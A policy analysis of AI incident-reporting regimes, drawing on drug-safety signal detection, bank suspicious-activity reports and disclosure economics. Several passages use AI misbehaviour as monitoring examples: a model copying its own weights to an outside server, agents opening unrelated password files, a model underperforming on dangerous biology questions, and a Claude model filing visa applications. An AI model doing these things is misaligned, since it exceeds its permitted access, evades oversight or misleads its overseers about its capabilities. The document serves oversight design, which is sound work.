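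| | Reports that name the event | Reports that don't | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 600 | 99,000 | 99,600 |

The event appears in 3% of the reports on this drug and 0.6% of the reports on other drugs. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio:

**(12 / 400) / (600 / 99,600) ≈ 5**

A ratio based on a few reports could easily be due to chance, so regulators also calculate a 95% range. They usually do this by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × s), where s is the square root of 1/12 − 1/400 + 1/600 − 1/99,600. Here s is about 0.29, so the range is 2.8 to 8.7.

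In a validation study, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) flagged a drug-event pair if the bottom of this range was above 1 and there were at least three reports. Another common rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from chance. The next table applies the EMA rule to three drugs with almost the same ratio.

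| Reports that name the event | Ratio | 95% range | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 33 | 5.0 | 0.7 to 35 | No |
| 3 of 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 to 15 | Yes |
| 12 of 400 | 5.0 | 2.8 to 8.7 | Yes |

A ratio of 5 doesn't mean the drug makes the event five times as likely. Patients who take a heart drug already have heart problems, so reports about that drug mention heart attacks more often than reports about a skin cream, even if the drug is harmless. Publicity can also produce a signal. Suppose eight of the 12 reports arrived in the two weeks after a newspaper story about the drug. Without them the ratio is 1.7, with a range from 0.6 to 4.5, and the signal disappears.

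A regulator that screens 10,000 harmless combinations of drug and event could flag as many as 250 of them by chance, because the bottom of a 95% range will be above 1 about one time in 40.

A flag is therefore a reason to read the reports and look for other evidence. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows how much sifting this takes. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 on drugs already on sale. That year the agency's staff reviewed in detail 1,201 potential signals from the database and other sources, such as medical journals. Its safety committee, which could not have read every report, assessed 60 confirmed signals, 27 of which had come through national regulators.

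According to PharmTech, an EMA study found that statistical screening could have detected safety issues earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of the cases that involved a clinically important reaction. It was no faster in the rest, and EMA recommends using both methods.

### The reactions nobody reports

Sponsors send the FDA too many reports, but doctors, whose reporting is mostly voluntary, send far too few. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The median was only slightly lower, at 85%, in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

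Even the most striking cases often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a more extensive form of Stevens-Johnson syndrome. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. A rule that treats one case as enough evidence works only if someone reports that case.

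At the median rate, 12 reports could represent about 200 cases. Under-reporting distorts the ratio when doctors are more likely to report a particular event for one drug than for the others, as they may be after a newspaper story. It wouldn't distort the ratio if doctors missed every reaction to every drug equally often. Missing reports also delay the first signal. If a drug has harmed 20 people and each case has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, there is only about a 12% chance that the regulator has received at least three reports. After 100 cases, the chance is about 94%.

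*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why doctors, nurses and pharmacists don't report. In 45% of the studies, some said they were afraid of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion. In 34%, some thought it nearly impossible to tell whether a drug was responsible. Both attitudes defeat the purpose of the system. A doctor doesn't need to know whether the drug was responsible if the regulator can compare thousands of reports. An engineer who sees one odd evaluation transcript could easily make the same mistake and not report it.

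### Assessing AI incidents together

Current AI rules mostly treat each incident separately. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that this misses harms that accumulate across incidents. They note that California's SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents, and that the EU's AI Act mentions harm spreading at scale but doesn't specify how to detect it. By contrast, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to combine incidents that have the same root cause.

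Gomez and colleagues designed criteria for when an incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents. In one, thousands of unconnected users used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people who hadn't consented, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. One image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but they rate the whole pattern at four or five. The case met the criteria only because assessors can group incidents that share a cause.

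Ten incidents chosen by the designers of the test can't show how often separate assessment fails. The grouped rating also relied on judgement, because the images didn't meet the scale's numerical description of level four in any single category of harm. But the basic argument doesn't depend on a large sample, because a rule that counts an image only if it is a disaster by itself will exclude every image.

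The same is true of evaluation anomalies. A developer could sort them by the three routes in the drug-trial rule, using thresholds it sets before looking at the data.

| Route | AI example | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| One striking case | A model copies its own weights to an outside server | At once |
| A few unusual cases | Agents on separate projects open password files that have nothing to do with their tasks | After a small fixed number, such as three in a month |
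| A pooled difference | A new model does worse on dangerous biology questions than on equally hard harmless ones, and the gap is wider than its predecessor's | When the gap passes a fixed size |

Pooling data across companies can reveal patterns that no single company would notice. Suppose five developers each run 2,000 similar agent tasks a month, and an agent opens an unrelated password file by harmless accident once in 2,000 tasks, so each developer should see about one case a month. In March, three of them see two cases and the other two see three. None has much reason to worry, because a developer would see two or more by chance in about 26% of months, and three or more in about 8%. Together, though, they have seen 12 cases instead of the expected five, and 12 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of months. The developers may all be using the same compromised software package,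 or training their models in a way that encourages this behavior.

Capability tests need a different kind of comparison. Suppose one company's model fails only the fifth stage of the pathogen test, and another's fails only the second. Each company could honestly conclude that its model can't complete the task, while a person with access to both models might get through all six stages. Only someone who sees both companies' stage-by-stage results would notice this risk.

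Suspected access to model weights is too rare and too urgent to assess by counting cases, and a developer shouldn't delay a report to wait for similar ones. Comparing the details of cases can still help. If an unknown machine connected to weights servers at two companies from the same address in the same week, a forgotten backup job is no longer a likely explanation.

### Who would hold the pool

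Each developer can already pool results from its own runs and models. Pooling them across companies requires an organization that rivals will trust with information about their failures. An industry body could start quickly, but its members would fund it, and officials might not see what it finds. A regulator could compel companies to contribute, but they would word their entries carefully because it could fine them. A government AI institute that tests models but doesn't punish developers seems the best choice, provided it must pass any serious cluster of signals to the authority that can act on it. It would also need to handle dangerous details securely.

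EudraVigilance is a useful model for access. EMA runs the database for all the EU's drug regulators, which share the work of monitoring nationally authorised drugs, and the public can see aggregated data. An AI pool could similarly give the institute full records, developers anonymised totals and everyone else a yearly summary.

The holder should also accept evidence from outside the companies. Gomez and colleagues studied ten incidents, one of which was a set of Russian influence campaigns uncovered by intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors. They point out that even a complete view of every developer's data would not have revealed the campaigns.

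Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend that mandatory AI reporting start with narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reports. They worry that broad or vague duties would discourage participation or swamp the system with poor data, and the FDA's experience supports that worry. But a pool consists mostly of minor anomalies, and the drug figures suggest that a voluntary system may collect only a small fraction of them. Requiring developers to send counts would avoid both problems. Each month a developer would report how many times each listed anomaly occurred and in how many runs, and would write a full account only when the pool's holder asked for one. The counts could come straight from automated monitors, so they wouldn't depend on an engineer's willingness to risk embarrassment.

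### Where the analogy with drugs fails

EMA's public database covers 4,525 active substances, so each drug can be compared with thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If one company supplied half of the reports, a rival's ratio would mostly reflect differences between the two companies. Disproportionality can only find a model that is worse than its peers, so if every model had the same fault, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would stand out.

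AI developers, unlike drug regulators, can count how often people use their product, but runs vary in length. Suppose a developer records 30 anomalies in 10,000 one-hour runs in March, and 60 in 10,000 three-hour runs in April. The rate per run has doubled, while the rate per hour has fallen by a third. Runs may also not be independent, so the 19 visa applications that a Claude model filed in August should probably count as one event in the pool. EudraVigilance has a milder version of this problem. It holds 31.2 million reports on about 17.9 million cases, so counting follow-up reports as new patients would overstate the number of patients.

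Comparing flagged transcripts with each other, as regulators do with drug reports, would avoid counting runs, but the result would depend on what else the monitor flags. For example, the 400 reports in the earlier table could be flagged transcripts from a new model, 12 of them involving password files. Adding a monitor that flags 2,000 harmless web page visits by that model would reduce the 12 from 3% of the model's flags to 0.5%. The ratio would drop from 5 to 0.8, although the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

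A drug stays the same from one report to the next, but a developer may change a model's training, instructions, tools and safeguards several times in the months it takes to collect a dozen reports. The developer may even have withdrawn the model by then. Each pooled report should therefore record the exact model version, its setup and the monitor that flagged the behavior. Analysts could then group reports on related models, though a fault may have appeared or disappeared between versions.

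Developers have a large advantage over drug companies, which can't give the same patient the same pill a thousand times under identical conditions. A developer can replay a scenario with the old and new models and have a comparison group by the next day, so it shouldn't wait for pooled data to show a high ratio before investigating. Three similar anomalies at different companies would be enough reason to start the replays, which would provide most of the evidence for or against a report.

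### Tolerance-based monitoring

Some harms never form a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07%, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This did not begin on any particular day, and many of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT. A rule that requires reports of incidents would either apply to this permanently, so a report would give the authority no new information, or never apply, so the authority would get no report about it.

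Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would likewise report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a known harm. The drug-trial rule already requires sponsors to report an increase in a known reaction.

Suppose a developer checks a random million conversations each week and normally finds 700 that show signs of a crisis. In most weeks, chance would move that figure by no more than about 50 in either direction. The developer could set the tolerance at 800 and report any week that exceeds it. If a new model raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.09%, the developer would find about 900 cases and file a report within a week, even though nobody could prove that the model had harmed any particular user.

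The companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations with the potential to "disempower" users. Gomez and colleagues observe that these categories only partly overlap. The researchers also want continuous measurement instead of occasional research papers. They acknowledge that, for rarer harms, too few incidents have been recorded to establish a reliable baseline, and that companies would probably have to combine their data.

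A developer that sets its own baseline can also avoid reporting. If the rate of a harm grows by 5% a month, and the developer resets its baseline every month and reports only increases of more than 10%, it will never report, even though the rate will be 80% higher after a year. With a fixed baseline, it would have to report in the second month. The authority should therefore approve any change to the baseline. It should also set an absolute ceiling on the rate, because a rate that never changes may have been too high from the start.

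## Counting the cost of false alarms

In the weight-theft example, increasing the cost of a false alarm from $0.2 million to $5 million raised the reporting threshold from 1% to 20%. Whoever designs a reporting regime controls much of that cost, because it depends on what a report must include, who sees it and what happens after it is filed.

### Who pays

| Who pays | Cost of a false alarm | What makes it large |
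|---|---|---|
| The developer | Staff time | A long form, or a full analysis due at the start |
| The developer | Delay | A rule that halts training or release until the authority replies |
| The developer | Bad publicity and legal exposure | Public reports, or reports that opponents can use in court |
| The authority | Reading and follow-up | Too many reports, or a duty to investigate each one |
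| The public | Needless fear, then indifference | Publishing claims before anyone has checked them |
| Everyone, through weaker security | A dangerous method falls into the wrong hands | Technical detail in the first report, copied to many offices |

Most of the burdens in the table are large only because of how the regime is designed. A confidential, one-page first report that doesn't stop any work places little burden on a developer. The authority's reading time is harder to avoid, because someone has to read a report to find out that it is a false alarm.

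Estimates of staff time vary widely, even for a report that firms have filed for decades. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) estimated that filing a suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, estimated 21.41 hours from a survey. The institute's members would like to file fewer reports, and the two figures may not cover the same work. But a legislator who counts only the time spent filling in the form will underestimate the cost.

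A false report can also hurt a third party. A bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former US presidential candidate, for money laundering, and the case reached the newspapers. An AI developer that reports a suspected theft of model weights may have to name an engineer who did nothing wrong.

Even a false alarm can create a security risk. Suppose a developer reports that its model may have given useful help with a pathogen, and experts later decide that the help fell short. The transcript attached to the report could still save an attacker some work. Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks, whereas sharing safety hazards is essential for learning. In a first report, the developer can state that a method exists and which model it affects, then share the method itself in a secure meeting.

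### When reports outnumber readers

In the weight-theft example, a developer that reports every positive check sends 114 reports a year, which cover 16 of the 20 real thefts. If the authority's office can read only 50 reports and picks them at random, its sample will cover about seven real thefts.

If the developer reports only alerts that fail two independent checks, it sends about 23 reports, 13 of them about real thefts, and the office reads them all. The developer misses three more thefts under this stricter rule, but the office learns of nearly twice as many as it would under the looser one.

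This result assumes that the checks make independent mistakes, that each report takes equally long to read, that a reader always recognises a real theft and that an unread report does no good. It also depends on staffing, because an office with enough staff to read 92 reports would see more real thefts under the looser rule.

When an office receives more reports than it can read, an extra report can take the place of another. If the office reads K of the N reports it receives, and R of those N are real, it reads K × R / N real reports on average. One more report raises that number only if its chance of being real is above R / N, which here is 14%. An unchecked alert has a 2% chance of being real, so sending it makes the office slightly less likely to find a theft. The 1% threshold calculated earlier is right only if somebody reads every report.

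A careful developer can't solve this alone. If ten developers each sent 114 reports to the same office, it would still see only about seven real thefts among 1,140 reports, or about one in 160. Even if one developer sent only its strongest cases, the office would struggle to find them among everyone else's weak ones.

Sorting the alerts helps, but how much depends on what the office sorts by. Suppose a quarter of the real alerts and a quarter of the harmless ones involve models that could contribute to a catastrophe. Five of the 20 real thefts would then involve such models.

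| Rule | Reports | Real thefts the office reads about | Grave thefts it reads about, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive, read at random | 114 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| One positive, grave reports read first | 114 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Two positives | 23 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| One positive for grave matters, two for the rest | 45 | 13.6 | 4.0 |

Reading the grave reports first more than doubles the number of grave thefts the office sees, though it doesn't increase the total. Setting a lower threshold for grave matters works even better, because all the reports fit within the office's capacity. Sorting by strength of evidence would also work. If developers sent every positive and marked those that had failed a second check, the office could read the marked reports first and would see about 14 real thefts.

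### Suspicious activity reports

American banks have faced this problem since 1996. They must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as an attempt to evade other reporting rules. They generally have 30 days to report after first detecting the facts, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. They must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious.

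The number of suspicious activity reports rose from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties across three cases in fiscal year 2025.

Much of the work banks do to detect and report suspicious activity has no result that they can see. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, the banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one.

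That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators also search them later without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted nearly 64 million searches of its data in 2025. The tax service's criminal investigators found at least one filing on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened that year. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing, so they use the reports far more often to support an existing case than to start a new one.

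An AI authority would need some reports for later reference and others for prompt action, and it could accept far more of the first kind. A database of odd transcripts can hold thousands of entries that nobody reads until a similar case turns up, but a report of suspected theft of model weights loses most of its value if an official finds it by searching a year later.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

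Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed how a penalty meant to produce information can destroy it. The economist's model of money-laundering enforcement has four steps:

1. A bank pays to monitor a transfer and gets an imperfect signal, high or low, of whether it is laundering.
2. The bank reports the transfer or stays silent. The report is too crude to convey how suspicious the bank is.
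3. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank reported.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a needless report, which costs the bank only the work of filing.

In this invented example, 2% of transfers are laundering, the signal is right 90% of the time, monitoring a transfer costs $100, and a report costs $1,000. The government in the model investigates in proportion to the chance of laundering, so suppose it uncovers 0.5% of the laundering among unreported transfers and about 34% among reported ones.

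A transfer with a low signal still has a 0.226% chance of being laundering. If the fine is F, staying silent about that transfer costs the bank, on average,

**0.00226 × 0.005 × F**

When the fine is above about $88 million, this exceeds $1,000, and the bank will report the transfer even though it looks innocent.

The fine can also be too small to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Monitoring transfers and reporting the 11.6% with a high signal costs the bank an average of $216 per transfer. This reduces its expected fine by 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.005 × F, where F is the fine, so F must be at least $2.4 million.

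| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering the government proves |
|---|---|---|
| Far below $2.4 million | Doesn't monitor or report | 4.4% |
| $2.4 million to $88 million | Monitors, and reports high signals | 31% |
| Above $88 million | Monitors, and reports everything | 4.4% |

When the bank reports everything, the government learns nothing from the reports, so investigators do no better than they would with no reports. The country is worse off than it would be without any fine, because the bank still pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

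If laundering became twice as harmful, the government would investigate twice as hard, and the upper limit on the fine would fall to $44 million. A fine of $60 million, which used to work, would now make the bank report everything. Takáts concludes that fines should go down as the harm goes up, the opposite of what most legislators would do. Cheaper reports would also lower the limit, to $8.8 million if a report cost $100 instead of $1,000.

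Takáts's evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and by about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN warned of "defensive filing", in which banks report regardless of suspicion to avoid scrutiny from regulators.

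This fits the model but doesn't prove it, because the series is short and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases after 1999. Italian data also suggest that pressure can improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The model allows for this, since a bank that faces too little pressure will report more usefully when the pressure rises. A regulator therefore has to find out whether more pressure would make reports more useful or less.

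Unlike banks, which report on their customers, AI developers report on their own products, so each report brings them some embarrassment as well as paperwork. That should make developers slower to over-report. But drug companies also report on their own products, and most of the expedited reports in the FDA's audit were still uninformative, so restraint isn't guaranteed. The narrow triggers in California and New York currently make a flood of reports unlikely, but a broad trigger with a large fine could produce one.

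### Cutting low-value reports

The US Treasury has spent the past year trying to reduce what banks file. FinCEN and four banking regulators explained in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a sum close to $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. Banks also needn't run a separate review after each report to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and people came to treat this as a requirement for such reviews. A Treasury official quoted by FinCEN (2025) said that reports should help the police without "overwhelming the system with noise".

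In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks move resources to higher-risk activity. It would reserve significant enforcement for significant or systemic failures to carry out a compliance programme, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* adds that FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. The proposal would lower the expected fine for a single miss, which is the remedy for excessive reporting in Takáts's model.

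PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is also considering higher dollar thresholds that would take account of how long a bank has known a customer. The case for raising them looks strong. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that the $10,000 cash threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation. That adjustment would have removed at least 90% of cash reports each year since 2014, and law enforcement looked at only a small percentage of them.

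However, the size of a transaction is a poor guide to how useful a report on it will be. The IRS found that the median amounts in the cash reports its investigators used were between $12,000 and $12,543. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed more than half of those reports. Police agencies told GAO that they feared losing useful reports in this way. A rule for AI could make the same mistake if it ranked reports by something easy to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of servers an agent reached.

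FinCEN also can't easily tell banks which reports to stop sending. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. From its first day, an AI authority should record what happened to each report and tell developers.

The Treasury's 2025 guidance confirms that a bank needn't document a decision not to report. This saves a lot of work across millions of alerts, but it would suit AI badly because a suspected theft of model weights is rare and potentially grave. The GDPR's duty to document decisions not to report is a better precedent.

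### What would reduce the cost

**Severity tiers** help an overloaded office the most, as the reading example shows. The authority should define the tiers by the harm that could follow. Developers left to choose will mark everything as grave if they are nervous and nothing if they are secretive. The definitions also have to be precise. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers facing unclear rules on safety defects denied that problems were safety-related, and how one later recalled vehicles for those same faults.

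Events that did no harm can go to a voluntary channel. Across the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, reporting mandates generally cover severe harm, and near-misses usually go to voluntary systems because there are so many of them. They cite one estimate that healthcare has up to 300 near-misses for each harmful event, so requiring reports of them all could swamp the serious cases.

Such a channel works only if companies use it. NASA runs one for American aviation that has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes names before passing reports on. The rail regulator copied the design, including NASA's role, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI may turn out more like rail. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost none of the unions that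 help run some aviation schemes. There are so few developers that the absence of even two or three would leave a large gap. It therefore makes sense to offer the channel in addition to mandatory monthly counts of anomalies.

Short preliminary reports reduce staff time and delay, and they keep dangerous detail out of the first message. But in Takáts's model, reports that take little effort encourage over-reporting. Takáts proposes a filing fee, which the government could return to the industry as a whole so that only the incentive remained. A fee would be a mistake for AI while the main worry is that developers won't report. It would be better to ask the developer to estimate the probability that the danger is real. The office could then read the most likely cases first, and after a few years it could check whether a developer's "10%" cases turn out to be real about one time in ten.

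Letting developers withdraw reports without penalty makes short reports much more useful, because the office doesn't have to read the withdrawn ones. In the reading example, suppose developers withdrew 60 of the 98 false alarms before the office got to them. Of the 54 reports left, 16 would be real, and the office would read about 15 of those instead of seven. Developers will withdraw reports only if doing so doesn't count against them. The office should keep a record of withdrawn reports in case a developer's explanation proves wrong.

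Keeping reports confidential removes most of the publicity and public fear, and some of the security risk. It doesn't reduce the number of reports, and it can hide the fact that an office has stopped reading them. Publishing yearly totals of reports received, read, withdrawn and confirmed would let outsiders notice if that happened, without exposing any company. Confidentiality also doesn't determine whether officials may use a report against its sender. Safe harbour rules have to settle that.

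Adding more readers may be the cheapest remedy. In the example, each unread report has a 14% chance of being real, and acting on a real one averts $20 million in losses. Reading one more report is therefore worth about $2.8 million, minus the cost of any follow-up. That is far more than the cost of an analyst's time. The work can be organised at scale, as it is in banking, where the IRS leads or takes part in teams in 94 federal judicial districts that meet regularly to pick out the reports worth pursuing.

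### When too many reports is the better error

People who worry about catastrophes often reply that a sensible rule would accept any number of false alarms, because a false alarm wastes some money while a missed theft of a dangerous model could kill many people. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* adds that the developer that first sees a theft or a credible weapons threat probably can't see the harm that follows, because no single organisation sees the whole path from incident to harm. The developer's own view that a signal looks minor is then a weak reason not to report it.

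The reply is right as long as the extra reports don't keep the office from reading the ones about real dangers. In the reading example, an office that picks reports at random learns of an average of 1.8 of the five grave thefts under the looser rule and 3.2 under the stricter one. A legislature that is more afraid of a catastrophe should therefore be less willing to adopt the looser rule unless the office also gets more readers or a way to sort the reports. With either, the office would learn of four of the thefts under the looser rule, which makes it the better choice.

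The official response must also be in proportion to the evidence. A phone call to the developer after a false alarm does very little harm, but an order to shut down a model does a great deal, and a 1% threshold would no longer make sense if officials often responded that way.

These conditions are easy to meet for suspected weight theft. If five developers each sent 114 reports a year, the authority would receive a little over two per working day, which a small team could read. The conditions are also easy to meet for a developer's first failure to rule out a dangerous capability, which will happen a few times a year at most. In both cases a legislature can safely choose to receive too many reports.

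Developers flag too many agent transcripts to report them all. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million, almost twice the number of suspicious activity reports that the American financial system files in a year. Even when the danger is grave, the developer has to sift the flagged transcripts first and report what it can't explain.

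## Keeping developers willing to look

A developer can report only what it finds, and it largely decides how hard to look. Nobody required Anthropic to search 481 million old transcripts. An engineer who sees an odd transcript can replay the scenario or close the file. If a duty to report makes findings burdensome, developers may not look as hard.

### When a report costs more than a test is worth

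Suppose a safety test costs $0.2 million and has a 5% chance of producing a finding that the law would cover. Such a finding is worth $10 million to the developer, which can fix the fault before customers meet it. With no duty to report, the test gains the developer, on average,

**0.05 × $10 million − $0.2 million = $0.3 million**

Now suppose the law requires a report, and each report costs the developer $8 million in delay, legal fees and lost business. A finding is then worth only $2 million, and the test loses $0.1 million on average, so the developer doesn't run it. The authority learns nothing, and the public loses a repair that the developer would have made without the duty to report.

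Outside audits can make the test worth running again. If an audit would catch the untested problem one time in five and lead to a $20 million fine, skipping the test has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.2 × $20 million, or $0.2 million. Running it costs $0.1 million, so the developer runs it.

Without audits, whether the test survives depends on how likely it is to find something. The table keeps the other figures the same.

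| Chance of a reportable finding | Highest reporting cost at which the test is still worth running |
|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing |
| 3% | $3.3 million |
| 5% | $6 million |
| 10% | $8 million |
| 50% | $9.6 million |

A duty to report therefore discourages developers most from running tests that are unlikely to find anything, such as a search through old transcripts for a kind of behaviour nobody has seen yet. They will mostly keep running tests that often find something.

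The analysis so far assumes that the developer obeys the law whenever it finds something. But it could also run the test, fix the fault and keep quiet. The next table shows its average gain or loss from each choice, assuming that an audit is as likely to catch a hidden finding as an untested problem and that the fine is the same for both.

| Choice | Duty, no audits | Audits and a $20 million fine | Audits and a $45 million fine |
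|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | 0 | −$0.2 million | −$0.45 million |
| Test and report any finding | −$0.1 million | −$0.1 million | −$0.1 million |
| Test and hide any finding | +$0.3 million | +$0.1 million | −$0.15 million |

Under a $20 million fine, the developer is better off testing but not reporting what it finds. Testing is worthwhile once the fine exceeds $10 million. But hiding a finding saves $8 million, and with a one-in-five chance of getting caught, only a fine above $40 million outweighs that. A legislature that wants developers to test and report should punish concealment much more heavily than not testing, if its auditors can tell the two apart.

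### Four economic models and their assumptions

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that forcing sellers to disclose test results can leave buyers knowing less. In their model, a single seller can test its product for free. Buyers can't see whether it has tested, but they can trust any result it publishes.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Buyers value a sound one at $100 and a faulty one at $40, and testing costs $1. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller tested the product and got a bad result, so they offer $40. The seller does better by testing and publishing, which brings in an average of $70, or $69 after the test. If disclosure is compulsory and buyers trust sellers to obey the law, they conclude that a silent seller never tested, so they offer $70 and the seller saves $1 by not testing.

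The second half of that argument applies to AI developers. If they have a duty to report but no duty to test, "we never ran that test" is a complete and believable defence. The first half applies poorly, because it relies on customers being suspicious of a silent developer and paying less for its product. Most of an AI model's customers would not be the victims if it helped someone make a pathogen, so they have little reason to pay less when the developer doesn't mention that risk. Voluntary disclosure would therefore not produce the thorough testing that the argument predicts.

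Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who may hide bad news gather too much information, because they profit from good results and lose nothing from bad ones. If they must disclose everything, their reward is closer to what the information is worth to the buyer, which is partly why Shavell favours a duty to disclose for sellers. But when a safety finding benefits people other than the buyer, the price doesn't reflect that benefit, and a developer with a duty to disclose will investigate too little.

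Polinsky and Shavell (2012) applied the question to dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. For a given amount of information, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use what the firm knows. But firms gather more information when they may keep bad results to themselves, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure better overall. The same holds if firms pay only for harm caused by their negligence. If they must pay for all the harm their products cause, even without negligence, the two rules work equally well because hiding a risk no longer saves them money.

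That last result is not a good reason to rely on lawsuits instead of reporting rules, because its assumptions fail where AI is most dangerous. It assumes the firm can pay for the harm, but no developer could pay for a pandemic. It also assumes victims can trace the harm to the firm, which is hard with a stolen model.

The closest model to a duty to tell an authority is in Laube and Böhme (2016), *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*. They assume that firms have little incentive to report a breach, so a regulator has to audit them and fine those that should have reported. An auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the firm hid it or never noticed it. In their model, a regulator may find it hard to set a penalty at which the law does more good than harm, even with optimistic assumptions about how useful the reports are.

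In the example above, one fine therefore has to deter both ignorance and concealment, so it must exceed $40 million. A developer that tested carefully and missed the problem could pay the same fine as one that buried it. How well Laube and Böhme's assumption holds for AI depends on what records exist. An auditor who finds a wiped machine can't tell ignorance from concealment, but dated records, such as those that OpenAI's 30-minute rule for flagged activity creates, would make it easier. A law could require such records, along with a short note whenever a developer cancels a planned safety test or ends an investigation early.

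### Evidence from older reporting systems

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009 across American states, which passed disclosure laws in different years. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. The study measured identity theft, so it can't show whether firms looked for breaches more or less. Even if some firms stopped looking, the laws could still reduce theft, because people who learn of a breach can protect themselves and firms that fear embarrassment may improve their security.

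Other evidence suggests that firms hold back the worst cases. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and 3.6% if it had withheld it. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. Some of the larger fall may be investors punishing the secrecy itself, and the data leave out attacks that nobody uncovered.

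Environmental law includes incentives for companies to look for their own violations. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and fix them. A company that meets every condition avoids the entire penalty based on the violation's seriousness, or 75% of it if it found the violation by chance rather than through a systematic audit. Many states went further and gave companies immunity or allowed them to keep their audits secret.

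*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Enforcement and immunity therefore seem to work together. The study was observational, however, and regulators may have targeted facilities that had more to disclose.

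The quality of the disclosures is less encouraging. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found by its usual methods. The typical self-disclosed violation was fairly minor and more likely to concern paperwork. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations, or the government may already have been finding them. An AI safe harbour could also receive mostly reports of trivial anomalies, yet look successful if judged by the number of reports.

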